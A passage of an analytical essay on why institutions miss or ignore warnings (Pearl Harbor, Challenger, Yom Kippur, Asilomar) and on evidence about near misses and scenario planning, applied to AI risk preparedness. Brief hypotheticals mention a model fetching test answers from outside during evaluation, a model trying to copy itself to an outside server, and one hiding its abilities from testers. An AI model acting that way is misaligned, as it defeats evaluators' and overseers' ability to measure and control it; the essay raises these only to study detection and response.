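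Bush strengthened the uranium committee and asked the National Academy of Sciences for another review. An earlier one had disappointed him, so this time he made sure that the chairman, Arthur Compton, had specific questions to answer about how much uranium a bomb needed and how much damage it would do. He sent the result to Roosevelt on 27 November (Nuclear Museum, 2014). According to Smyth, Bush decided at this stage that the chance of a bomb justified an all-out effort and that Briggs's organisation was not suited to running it.

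The first steps of the American response failed inside the uranium committee because its members had never seen the papers and so could not recognise their importance. The response worked elsewhere because the same papers had arrived by another route. In Britain, Tizard had doubts of his own and could have stopped the work as easily as Briggs did, but he gave the question to people who could test it.

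The comparison is imperfect because Britain was at war and within reach of German bombers while the United States was still at peace, which could explain much of Britain's urgency. The British group also had a narrower question, whether anyone could build a bomb in time for the war.

A quick response does not prove that a warning was correct. Frisch and Peierls feared a German bomb, and Germany never came close to building one. Given what they knew in 1940, starting work was still reasonable, but it had consequences that nobody had accounted for. According to the Department of Energy's history, internal British discussions of the MAUD report probably first alerted Soviet intelligence to the bomb.

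### Israel in 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on the afternoon of 6 October 1973. The Agranat Commission, Israel's official inquiry, found that military intelligence had received plenty of warning signs. Its analysts misread them because they believed that Egypt would not go to war until it could strike airfields deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. These beliefs became known as "the conception". Egypt did not yet have the aircraft for such strikes, so the analysts took its troop movements for an exercise.

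On 1 October a junior intelligence officer, Binyamin Siman-Tov, wrote that the exercise might be a cover for war. His superior did not pass the assessment on.

Israel had received a similar warning that spring, when intelligence pointed to an attack in May. The chief of staff, David Elazar, put the army on alert and called up some reservists, although Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war was unlikely. The alert was expensive, and no attack came. Zeira appeared to have been right, which gave his colleagues another reason to believe him in October.

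Historians disagree about whether Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had planned to attack in May and then postponed it. If he had, the alert was less of a false alarm than it seemed. Either way, one expensive alert without an attack was weak evidence about whether an attack would come in the autumn, and with two armies on the border, mobilising again could easily have been worth the cost.

A precise warning finally arrived on the night of 5 October, when an Egyptian source told the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that the war would begin the next day. Early the next morning, Elazar asked for a general mobilisation, but the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, wanted a smaller one. Prime Minister Golda Meir settled the dispute at about nine o'clock by approving a large call-up. The attack began shortly before two that afternoon, about four hours earlier than the Israelis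 expected. Their leaders had recognised the danger by then, but the reserves needed more than a few hours to reach the front.

### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew. The presidential commission chaired by William Rogers traced the accident to rubber seals, called O-rings, that had failed to contain hot gas at a joint in one of the booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had seen damaged seals after earlier flights. One engineer, Roger Boisjoly, had warned his managers in July 1985 that a failure could kill a crew.

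In a conference call the night before the Challenger launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers recommended that NASA not launch if the seals were colder than 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the lowest temperature on any previous flight. NASA managers objected strongly. Thiokol's managers then left the call for a private discussion and reversed the recommendation, although their engineers still disagreed. The senior NASA officials who gave final approval never heard about the dispute.

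Before the Challenger launch, people had noticed the danger and understood it. NASA launched anyway, partly because the people who understood the danger best had no power to stop the launch. Over previous flights, NASA had also come to accept some damage to the seals, a process the sociologist Diane Vaughan later called the normalisation of deviance.

The engineers' evidence looked weaker on the call than it was. Seals had leaked on the coldest flight but also on a warm one, so NASA's managers saw no clear connection with temperature. They were looking only at flights with damage. The commission added the flights without damage, for which data had been available at the time of the call, and the pattern became obvious. All four flights with seals at 63 degrees or below had damage, compared with only three of the twenty at 66 degrees or above.

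### A pause before any harm

Some biologists in the 1970s chose to wait when they faced a new capability. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus, known to cause tumours in rodents, into a species of bacteria that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment because other scientists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread the viral genes. Within two years, researchers had found easier ways to combine DNA from different species, so many more laboratories would soon be able to do it.

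In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment, and scientists appear to have complied. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would introduce DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer.

In February 1975, about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. Experiments judged more dangerous would require more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in 1976.

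The response chain was unusually short because the people who noticed the danger understood the science and could respond themselves by not doing certain experiments. Kimmel, by contrast, could not have kept up his patrols without aircraft from Washington, and Boisjoly could not cancel a launch. The pause was also temporary and did not affect most biology research.

Asilomar was probably a false alarm, at least about the dangers that worried people most. No known outbreak came from these experiments, and regulators relaxed the rules as evidence of safety built up. James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to regret it. But the biologists had no such evidence in 1974, and a few months' delay was a small harm compared with an epidemic. The organisers also kept the problem manageable by leaving out biological weapons and wider ethical questions, so the meeting offers little guidance on those.

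### What studies of disasters leave out

Most of these cases are famous because they ended badly. Anyone who studies only such cases will find an ignored warning in nearly every one, and may conclude that ignoring warnings usually leads to disaster. The people on the Challenger call made a similar error by looking only at damaged seals. To learn how much a warning is worth, a researcher also needs cases where officials ignored one and nothing happened, and cases where they acted on one.

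Cases where a warning was acted on and prevented a disaster are harder to find than cases where it was not acted on, because governments rarely hold inquiries when nothing has gone wrong, and a prevented disaster may leave no trace. *Early warning revisited*, published by the Israeli military, notes that researchers have studied strategic surprise mainly by analysing intelligence failures.

In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, the political scientist Erik Dahl compared attacks that succeeded with attacks and terrorist plots that intelligence helped to stop. The usual explanations for failing to stop an attack are noise, as Wohlstetter argued, and a lack of imagination. Dahl found that stopping an attack depended on precise intelligence about that particular attack and decision makers who were willing to listen to it, not on better analysis or more imagination.

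According to a review by Air University Press, Dahl argues that the Americans lacked precise intelligence before Pearl Harbor and that their commanders responded badly to what they had. He rejects the common view that they had enough intelligence and simply misread it. The Martin-Bellinger estimate supports his claim that the intelligence was imprecise. It was accurate about the kind of attack, but nobody could use it to choose which morning to send up patrols.

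Six months later, the same navy had the combination that Dahl describes, a precise warning and a receptive commander, which it had previously lacked. American codebreakers learned that Japan was planning to attack a place it called AF, which they suspected was Midway, an atoll north-west of Hawaii. To check, they had the base there send an unencrypted report that it was short of fresh water. The Japanese soon reported in a message that AF was short of water. Kimmel's successor, Chester Nimitz, believed his intelligence officers, although some people in Washington did not, and he had carriers waiting when the Japanese arrived.

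Dahl's sample is fairer than a list of disasters, but it has limits. It is easy to call a decision maker receptive after he has acted, so a researcher needs evidence of his attitude from before the warning arrived. Some of the plots that police stopped might have collapsed on their own. Both groups consist of real attacks and plots, so comparing them cannot show how often a precise warning turns out to be false. Measuring that would require collecting cases like the Israeli alert of May 1973, including the many that never became well known.

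If Dahl is right, rehearsal can supply only part of what an institution needs. It might make officials more willing to listen, and it might have led the navy to reconsider the 75-foot rule or send radar reports to a more senior officer, but Kimmel could not have learned the date of the attack from it. When precise intelligence is unlikely, an institution does better to look for protection it can keep in place all the time, such as the light torpedo net that Kimmel was still waiting for.

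## Why organisations fail to act

Kimmel lacked the aircraft for daily patrols, Briggs left the British papers in his safe, and the engineers who understood Challenger's seals had no power to stop the launch. Practice might have exposed a chairman who did not pass papers on, or an approval process that left out the engineers, but it could not have produced more aircraft. The second premise, that institutions fail to act partly for reasons practice can remove, depends on how much inaction has causes that practice could expose.

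### Information that nobody puts together

In January 1968, an express train hit a road transporter that was carrying a 120-ton transformer over an automatic level crossing at Hixon, in the English Midlands. Eleven people died. The crossing gave drivers 24 seconds' warning of a train, and the transporter needed about a minute to get across. The railway expected drivers of slow loads to telephone the signalman first, but neither the crew nor their police escort did. More than a year earlier, the same haulier had nearly lost a vehicle at another crossing of this type and had complained to the railway, which dismissed the complaint.

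The British sociologist Barry Turner compared the public inquiries into Hixon and two other disasters. *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (Turner, 1976) found that the three had several causes in common, including rigid beliefs within institutions and neglect of complaints from outside. At Hixon, the railway knew how quickly trains arrived and the haulier knew how slowly its transporters moved. Neither fact revealed the danger on its own, and nobody was responsible for comparing them. Turner later called the period in which such problems build up unnoticed the incubation of a disaster, a term that the essay *Disaster Incubation* traces to his 1978 book *Man-Made Disasters*.

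Turner also described decoys, which are visible problems that draw attention away from the real one. In 1966, a tip of coal waste at Aberfan in Wales slid onto a school and nearby houses and killed 144 people. Residents had worried mainly about the very fine waste on the tip. Stopping deliveries of it seemed to deal with the danger, but the tip itself was unstable.

People sometimes withhold information on purpose. *Sources of technology failure* (2023) points out that staff at every level have a reason to hide mistakes and near misses, and that directors of separate units often fail to share anomalies that affect each other's systems. At an AI company, the security team might see odd network traffic during a test while the evaluation team sees an unusually high score. Only someone who knew about both would suspect that the model had fetched the answers from outside.

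### How a fault becomes normal

Putting the information together does not help if people no longer find it alarming. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan traced the normalisation of deviance to a cycle that NASA repeated over years of shuttle flights. Engineers noticed a possible danger, officially acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence and officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. When the next anomaly appeared, they compared it with the last one they had accepted instead of with the original standard.

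Small steps of this kind add up quickly. Suppose a company lets each new model break its instructions up to 10 per cent more often than the previous one. After eight models the rate can be more than double the original, although nobody approved a doubling.

Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how the engineers tried to fix the faulty seals, partly with heat-resistant putty, and how the fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back. In *System Effects*, Vaughan adds that every mission had anomalies on many parts, since the shuttle was still experimental even though NASA treated it as an ordinary working vehicle. Damage to one part therefore did not stand out.

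The same thing happened with the shuttle Columbia in 2003. Insulating foam hit its wing during launch, and the shuttle later broke up, killing all seven astronauts. Foam had come loose on more than four-fifths of the 79 earlier missions for which NASA had pictures. Most of the managers from 1986 had left by then, which is good evidence that replacing individuals does not fix the problem. Stricter obedience does not fix it either, because the people Vaughan studied were largely following the rules for accepting a risk.

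### Luck that looks like success

An anomaly is easier to accept when the mission ends well. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published experiments on outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* repeats one of these experiments. Participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition who could have an operation. It would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. Some participants learned that the operation had succeeded and others that it had failed. They rated the decision to operate more highly when the patient survived, although the risk was the same in both versions.

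Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, applied this to events that luck alone keeps from being disasters. They asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a fictional project manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft. Under pressure of time, the manager had skipped an investigation of a possible design flaw and gone without a peer review. Each participant read one of three endings:

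- The mission succeeded without trouble.
- The flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft happened to be at an angle to the sun that let it keep working.
- The flaw caused the same problem, the angle was unlucky, and the mission failed.

Participants rated the lucky manager about the same as the successful one, and rated both significantly differently from the manager whose mission failed. The lucky and unlucky managers had made identical decisions, and in both cases the flaw had turned out to be real. A company that rewards managers on this basis will promote some of them for being lucky.

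A second set of studies tested whether near misses also change what people do next. Participants operated a simulated Mars rover and decided each day whether to drive. *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), an article for managers by Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen, gives the figures for one version. The forecast put the chance of a severe sandstorm at 95 per cent, and such a storm had a 40 per cent chance of wrecking the wheels, so driving carried a 38 per cent risk of disaster. Half the participants also read that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. About three-quarters of that group chose to drive, compared with 13 per cent of the others.

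Surviving a danger can be a good reason to feel safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator thinks the chance of a storm wrecking the rover's wheels is equally likely to be 40 per cent or 5 per cent. Her estimate of the risk in the next storm is 22.5 per cent. If the rover then survives three storms, she should lower her estimate to about 12 per cent, because survival is more likely if storms are fairly safe. But a participant who accepts the stated 40 per cent has no reason to revise it after past luck. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether people were revising their estimates in this way, and found that those with near-miss information felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability. They suggest that the feeling comes from quick association and the estimate from applying rules.

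Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that the effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. They studied hurricanes, cruises and oil rigs, and counted only good outcomes that depended on chance, not last-minute rescues. People took more risks after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions if they saw it as one that almost happened. For an AI company, the equivalent might be a model that tries to copy itself to an outside server and fails because the server happens to be offline. One team could report that no breach occurred, and another that the company had no working defence.

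Records from real organisations support the same conclusion, though less firmly than the experiments do. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of anomalies on unmanned NASA missions from 1989 to 2010. Staff recognised more near misses when leaders stressed safety and the project's importance, but such leaders may also differ in other ways that could explain this result. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied airlines too, according to Georgetown University's McDonough School of Business. Airlines improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those without a clear sign of it.

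Tinsley writes that near misses precede many, perhaps most, man-made disasters. But nobody catalogues the near misses that led to nothing, as the risk consultant Peter Sandman points out in *interpreting near misses*, so the claim has the same problem as other lessons drawn only from disasters. The rover experiment avoids this problem because it has a comparison group, but its participants had no career or budget at stake.

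### False alarms and threats

After a near miss, people may wrongly conclude that a danger is small. A false alarm may lead them to think that the person who raised it is unreliable, as happened in Israel in 1973, when the May alert made the October warnings less credible.

People do not always react this way. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes in 1996. Forecasters warned South Carolina about Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. Dow and Cutter found no sign that residents took the later Hurricane Fran less seriously as a result. But in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes killed more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation rise in that share was associated with 12 to 29 per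 cent more expected deaths.

The two findings are compatible. Bertha was a single error, and residents could see that the storm was real and had struck their neighbours. The tornado study measured a long record of warnings, many followed by nothing visible. Warnings about AI capabilities may be more like the tornado warnings, because if a company adds a safeguard and no attack follows, outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguard worked or was never needed.

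People can also respond badly to a warning they believe. *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (Staw, Sandelands and Dutton, 1981) argues that individuals, groups and organisations react to serious threats in similar ways. They take in less information, from fewer channels, and control moves up the hierarchy to fewer people. Both changes push them towards the response they have learned best. That can work well if the threat is familiar, but if it is new, leaders may stop listening to junior staff when those staff know something the leaders don't.

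Staw and colleagues based this theory on earlier research, much of it on stress in individuals, and did not collect new data. More than forty years later, DeBode and Mazzei (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, still called for research on which threats produce rigid responses and under what conditions. The theory is plausible, but a crisis team will not necessarily freeze.

If people under threat fall back on what they know best, a drill can give them a better response to fall back on, but it also strengthens that response for emergencies it may not suit. *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis* similarly considers habits sometimes useful but often harmful in a large, unforeseen emergency. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) recommends crew resource management, a kind of training developed for airline crews in which junior members learn to speak up about problems and captains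 learn to ask for their views. These habits are useful whatever the emergency, so practising them carries less risk of strengthening the wrong response.

### Authority and cost

People in a well-informed group may each wait for someone else to act. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students talking over an intercom heard another participant apparently having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others were listening. All of them heard the same thing, but those who thought others were listening could assume that somebody else would help.

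Organisations often assign people a job without giving them everything it requires. A NASA presentation on safety uses a formula from Bryan O'Connor, a former astronaut: accountability = responsibility × authority × capability. Because the terms are multiplied, someone with no authority has no accountability, however responsible and skilled she is. During the space shuttle Columbia's last flight, engineers wanted the military to photograph the damaged wing. Managers looked for a person who had made the pictures a formal requirement, found nobody, and dropped the request. The engineers had the skill to judge the damage and felt responsible for judging it, but they had no authority to order the photographs.

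Someone with clear authority to decide may still choose not to act, because acting would cost her more than it would save her. In the earlier example, the avoidable loss was twenty times the cost of acting, so the office acted on an alarm with a 14 per cent chance of being right. Suppose the decision belongs instead to a company that would pay the whole cost of delaying a model but suffer only a tenth of the harm, with the public suffering the rest. The company's avoidable loss is only twice its cost of acting, so its threshold is 50 per cent. It would ignore the first alarm and act only after a second independent alarm raised the chance of danger to 57 per cent.

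Competition raises the threshold further. If there is an even chance that a rival's model will cause the same harm anyway, a delay prevents only half as much harm on average. The company would then have to be certain of the danger just to break even on the delay.

Better analysis would not change the decision in this example, because nobody is confused or badly informed. The company would decide differently if the law made it pay for more of the harm, or if a rule bound both it and its rival. The problem affects preparation as well as response. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* argues this for emergencies involving several AI companies. Individual managers have similar reasons to wait, because everyone can see what a delayed product costs, but a manager who prevents a disaster usually cannot prove that it would have happened.

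### Are surprises inevitable?

Scholars disagree about to what extent better organisation can overcome these causes. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that intelligence failures are inevitable. He thought the worst mistakes usually came from the leaders who received the intelligence rather than the analysts. The evidence before an attack is ambiguous, and busy leaders read it in light of what they already believe.

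Betts also expected most reforms to create new problems. A more sensitive warning system misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms, so people begin to ignore it. An official devil's advocate is assigned to argue against the prevailing view, so colleagues soon expect the objections and can politely disregard them. Betts still favoured modest improvements, and later urged governments to plan defences that could survive a surprise.

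Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins, who study management, are much more hopeful. *Predictable Surprises* (2004) is about events that catch people unprepared even though they had all the information needed to foresee them. Its main example is the attacks of 11 September 2001. American officials had known for years that airport security was weak and that terrorists were interested in using airliners as weapons, but airlines resisted the cost of improvements. Bazerman and Watkins want leaders to recognise such problems, prioritise them and mobilise people to deal with them. Scenario planning is one of the tools they recommend for recognising the problems.

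Some of this disagreement comes from studying different problems. Betts mainly studied enemies who hid their plans and leaders who needed to know whether an attack was coming soon. Stronger cockpit doors, by contrast, would have helped against hijackers whenever they attacked. Weak software security is the sort of problem Bazerman and Watkins describe, since it is well known and the repairs are useful whichever model finds the flaws. A model that hides its abilities from testers would be closer to the problem Betts studied.

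The two sides also make different predictions about reform. An institution that tries to improve its warnings will mostly just become easier to alarm if Betts is right, but should become better at telling real dangers from harmless events if Bazerman and Watkins are. Suppose the office, which now catches 80 per cent of dangers and raises alarms about 10 per cent of harmless results, starts catching 90 per cent of dangers. If its alarms about harmless results rise to 20 per cent, its judgement has not improved under the standard statistical model of detection. Among the 1,000 results, it catches two more dangers, worth 40 units in total, but raises 100 more false alarms, which lose one unit each. If false alarms stay at 10 per cent, the reform has made the office better at telling dangers from harmless results.

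To settle the question, researchers would need to count both missed dangers and false alarms, in institutions that had adopted such reforms and in similar ones that had not. Disasters are rare, so this would take many institutions or many years. Researchers could run a quicker test by giving experts files on obscure past cases, only some of which ended in disaster. The files would contain only what officials knew at the time. If the experts could pick out the disasters, that would support Bazerman and Watkins, whose examples come from events with known endings. Betts's position would look stronger if the experts did little better than chance.

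David Mandel and Alan Barnes, in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), scored 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them generally accurate and, if anything, too cautious. This is evidence against a very pessimistic view of analysis, but Betts could reply that he never put the main blame on analysts, and that these were routine forecasts, which reveal little about rare surprises.

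### What practice can reach

Unclear authority is probably the easiest cause of inaction to fix through rehearsal, because no one's judgment has to improve. If the head of security and the head of research each expect the other to withdraw a model, a tabletop exercise can reveal this within an hour. The company can then make one person responsible, name a deputy, and give both the access they need.

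Practice can probably also speed up recognition. Staff can review their own near misses and ask what would have happened with slightly worse luck. This encourages the interpretation that led people in the 2012 experiments to take precautions. But those experiments measured choices made soon afterwards, so they give little reason to think one session would still affect a decision a year later.

An exercise may not change competitive incentives. It could correct managers who had underestimated how much of the harm would fall on their own company, and it could bring rivals together to draft an agreement. But managers who understand their position and have no agreement with rivals will still have the same reasons to go ahead after an exercise. The second premise therefore holds for only some failures to act. Failures caused by commercial incentives may matter most when a dangerous model is also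 profitable.

| Cause of inaction | Effect of rehearsal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Information split between units | Exposes it only | Participants may discover a missing link, but managers must change who receives which reports |
| Faults that become normal | Exposes it only | An outsider may question an accepted fault, but the standard slips in everyday decisions |
| Near misses that look like successes | Could remove it | Staff can practise asking what luck contributed, though they may need to repeat this |
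| Earlier false alarms | Exposes it only | Staff can learn how many false alarms to expect, but trust depends on the real record |
| Narrowed attention under threat | Could remove part of it | Practice makes speaking up more familiar, but a narrow drill may strengthen the wrong habit |
| Unclear authority | Could remove it | The institution can name a decision maker and a deputy and give them the necessary powers |
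| Costs to the decider, benefits to others | Leaves it untouched | Only a change in liability, rules or agreements alters who pays |

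## Whether scenarios change judgment

Most experiments on the third premise, that rehearsal changes something in an institution, have studied its effect on people's judgment, usually with scenario planning as the form of rehearsal. Researchers can easily ask people the same questions before and after a workshop, but few companies will let them change the chain of command.

### Two uncertainties, four futures

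Planners often write scenarios with the scenario-axes method, which builds on the simple grid that disappointed Wack at Shell. *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style* (Bodin, Chermack and Coons, 2016) describes a typical version. Consultants interview an organisation's leaders and agree on a question. In a workshop, staff list the uncertainties that could affect the answer and rank them by how uncertain they are and how much they matter. Two of the highest-ranked become the axes of a grid, which gives four futures. The consultants write a story about each, and staff say whether they find the stories plausible. In a final workshop, staff plot the risk and return of each important decision in all four futures.

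Suppose a hospital authority wants to protect its computers from AI models that find software flaws. It doesn't know whether a few companies will keep such models to themselves or anyone will be able to download one. It also doesn't know whether software makers will repair flaws within days or months. It is considering minor upgrades, round-the-clock monitoring, or replacing all its old systems. The table shows each option's net benefit in millions of pounds, using invented numbers.

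| Future | Minor upgrades | Monitoring | Full replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few have the models, repairs are quick | 3 | 1 | −4 |
| Few have the models, repairs are slow | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Anyone has the models, repairs are quick | −2 | 6 | 3 |
| Anyone has the models, repairs are slow | −15 | 8 | 20 |

An authority that planned only for the future in the top row would choose minor upgrades, and would lose £15 million if the bottom row came true. Monitoring does some good in every future, so planners would call it robust. But full replacement has a higher average benefit if the bottom row has more than a one-in-five chance and the other three share the rest equally. The grid makes the authority look at futures it might have ignored, but the authority still needs some idea of how likely those futures are before it can choose between monitoring and replacement.

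### More confident or less

Advocates of scenario planning often recommend it as a cure for overconfidence. The two early experiments on this reached opposite conclusions.

Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, had MBA students forecast figures for strategic issues they chose, such as a profit margin or market share, and put a range around each forecast. The students widened their ranges after using scenarios, which means they had become less sure. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) asked psychology undergraduates for forecasts covering five decades on subjects such as the world's population and the murder rate in Chicago. Students who used one or more scenarios became more confident than a control group.

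Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, suggest two explanations for the difference: only Kuhn and Sniezek had a control group, and Schoemaker's students knew more about what they were forecasting. The second seems plausible, because a business student who imagines a price war has found another way for her forecast to go wrong, while a psychology student with no particular opinion about murder in Chicago may treat a detailed story as information.

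Neither change is an improvement in itself. If only half of the ranges someone is 90 per cent sure of contain the right answer, she should widen them. If nearly all of them do, she could narrow them. To find out whether scenarios helped, a researcher would have to wait and check the forecasts, which takes a long time when they cover fifty years.

### Three studies of transport experts

Phadnis and colleagues tested people who do this kind of planning for a living. They ran workshops at three American transport organisations that wanted advice on investments for the next 30 years. The participants included company owners, transport executives and government planners.

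The researchers had written four scenarios about the future of freight and used three or four of them in each workshop. A few days before each workshop, the experts said which investments they would recommend and, in the first two studies, how confident they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert one scenario to read, balancing the groups by type of employer. At the workshop, each group discussed its scenario and voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in it. After lunch, everyone heard about all the scenarios and looked for investments that did well in most of them. The experts answered the original questions again after the morning session and at the end of the day.

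The first study, at a state transport department, covered 16 possible investments. By the end of the day, the experts had changed their recommendation or their confidence in 189 of 343 judgments, or 55.1 per cent. The second study, at a port, covered 15 investments, and the experts changed 198 of 285 judgments, or 69.5 per cent. Average confidence in the second study rose only from 0.811 to 0.814, on a scale where 1 is certainty, because some experts became more confident and others less.

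These workshops had no control group, because the organisations wanted every expert's advice. Some judgments would probably have changed anyway, since people do not always answer the same question the same way twice in a week. An expert who went from 85 to 75 per cent sure counted as having changed her judgment. The second study also measured confidence on seven levels instead of four, which gave people more ways to register a small change.

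The direction of the changes is better evidence than their number. In the second study, 47.2 per cent of the judgments that changed after the morning session became more favourable to the investment. The figure was 62.9 per cent when the expert's group had voted the investment useful in its scenario. Since the experts did not choose their scenarios, this suggests that the scenarios' content mattered. But the experts had just taken part in those votes, and some may have wanted their later answers to match their votes.

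If the content did matter, the morning result is slightly worrying. The organisations were asking what to build for the next 30 years, whatever those years might bring, and the experts moved towards the future they happened to have read about. A tabletop exercise usually has only one story, so it could have the same effect. Officials who spend a day on a scenario about a stolen AI model may then want to put too much of the budget into preventing theft.

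In both studies, experts who were certain to begin with changed only about 36 per cent of their judgments after the morning session, compared with averages of 56 and 71 per cent for all experts. Part of the gap may be an artefact, because someone at the top of the scale cannot become more confident. But if the gap is real, scenarios have the least effect on people who feel sure of their plans, who may well include a minister or chief executive.

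The third study, at a federal agency, tested whether scenarios made people want more flexible plans. Twenty-seven experts chose among four strategies for each of 13 kinds of infrastructure. The least flexible strategy was to carry out specific projects, and the most flexible was to set aside money for that kind of infrastructure. Support for the least flexible strategy fell from 65 to 50 per cent during the exercise, while support for the second most flexible rose from 12 to 23 per cent.

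A flexible plan would be useful for AI because an institution with uncommitted money and staff can respond to an event that none of its scenarios described. However, the questionnaire pointed out how flexible each strategy was, and people who have just spent a day on several different futures can probably guess which answer the organisers hope for. The experts were also not accountable for the recommendations. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that future research examine how long the effect of a scenario exercise lasts.

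### Attention to the worst case

Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) did have a comparison group in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*. They asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, with several goals and a great deal of uncertainty. Everyone used a decision tool that encouraged them to explore many strategies, but some had a version with scenarios and others a version with forecasts.

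Both groups explored the strategies in similar ways, but the scenario group chose robust ones significantly more often, apparently because it paid more attention to the worst futures. Because both groups did the same task, this study gives better evidence than the transport studies do that scenarios themselves can change a choice.

The robust choice can be the wrong one. In the hospital example, someone who concentrates on the bottom row will reject minor upgrades and choose monitoring. She avoids a very expensive mistake if the future in that row is a real possibility, but she gives up £2 million if it is almost impossible and the top row is nearly certain.

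Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when only the wording of a problem changes. For example, patients may accept an operation when told that 90 in 100 people survive it, but refuse it when told that 10 in 100 die. Scenario planning reduced this bias. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that the students rated their own decisions, and the work of thinking through several futures may have led them to rate those decisions more highly.

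The framing result could matter for near misses, since people's reactions to those also depend on how they interpret them. If scenario planning makes people less sensitive to wording, an AI company's managers might react the same way to an incident report whether it stressed the danger or the lucky outcome. Nobody seems to have tested this.

Other researchers have asked people how they usually make decisions. Bodin and colleagues surveyed 170 people at ten organisations before and after scenario projects and found that they had moved towards an intuitive style, relying more on hunches and feelings. A comparison group of 44 people who had not taken part in the projects also answered both surveys, but they had volunteered to do so and may have differed from the planners in other ways.

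A more intuitive official might recognise a danger faster but might also be wrong more often. Chermack and colleagues summarise a 2026 article by Eugene Sadler-Smith and Ashley Metz, who support a larger role for intuition in scenario planning but warn that expert intuition can reinforce business as usual. For example, an engineer who has seen many harmless anomalies learns to feel that the next one will be harmless too.

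### When too many futures seem likely

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for scoring political experts' forecasts, found that scenarios can make judgment worse. He had experts imagine different ways Canada might break up and Japan's economy might develop. According to Econlib (2006), the probabilities they gave beforehand added up to about 100 per cent, as they should when exactly one outcome must happen. After the exercise, the average total for Canada was 158 per cent.

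Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert starts with a 75 per cent chance that Canada stays together, 15 per cent that only Quebec leaves, and 10 per cent that the whole country falls apart. She then imagines in detail how Quebec might leave, and how Alberta might drift towards the United States afterwards. Each story seems believable as she imagines it, so she raises the two break-up figures to 50 and 38 per cent. She lowers the chance that Canada stays together only to 70 per cent, so the total is now 158. Dividing each number by 1.58 brings the total back to 100, but leaves only a 44 per cent chance that Canada stays together. The exercise has made a break-up look more likely than not, although she has learned nothing new about Canada.

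The effect of scenarios on judgment is related to the conjunction fallacy, in which people think a detailed story is more likely than one of its parts. "A strike at a chip factory delays a new AI model" cannot be more likely than "a new AI model is delayed", but many people find it easier to believe. Schoemaker thought that scenario planning works by using this kind of error to counter overconfidence. If an expert is too sure that nothing will change, vivid stories about change may make her more realistic. But it is hard to know when to stop, and Tetlock's experts overshot. The exercise raised the probabilities they gave to events that did not happen.

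The effect was largest among people a planner would be keen to invite. Tetlock calls experts who draw on many ideas "foxes" and those who rely on one big theory "hedgehogs". Foxes usually forecast better, but in this exercise the foxes who specialised in the country concerned made the biggest errors. The hedgehogs did better because they dismissed the odd stories.

Overestimating the chance of danger can lead to losses. In the earlier example of a government office that examines 1,000 surprising AI results, 2 per cent are dangerous, and acting is worthwhile above a 5 per cent chance of danger. Suppose a vivid exercise convinces the staff that 6 per cent are dangerous. They would then act on every result without waiting for a test. This would cost 1,000 units and prevent losses of 400, for a net loss of 600. If they had acted only when a test indicated danger, they would have gained 206.

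Tetlock's result is consistent with the steady confidence that Phadnis and colleagues found. Phadnis and colleagues asked experts how sure they were about a recommendation, while Tetlock asked how likely various events were. An expert could leave a workshop as confident as before that the port needs a new rail line, but overestimating the chance of a trade war.

Many scenario planners would reply that they never ask for probabilities. They think there are too many possible futures to judge by anything except plausibility, according to Tetlock and Scoblic's *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (2021). But an institution that spends money on one danger instead of another is acting as if it had probabilities, even if nobody has written them down. Writing them down lets someone notice when they add up to more than 100 per cent.

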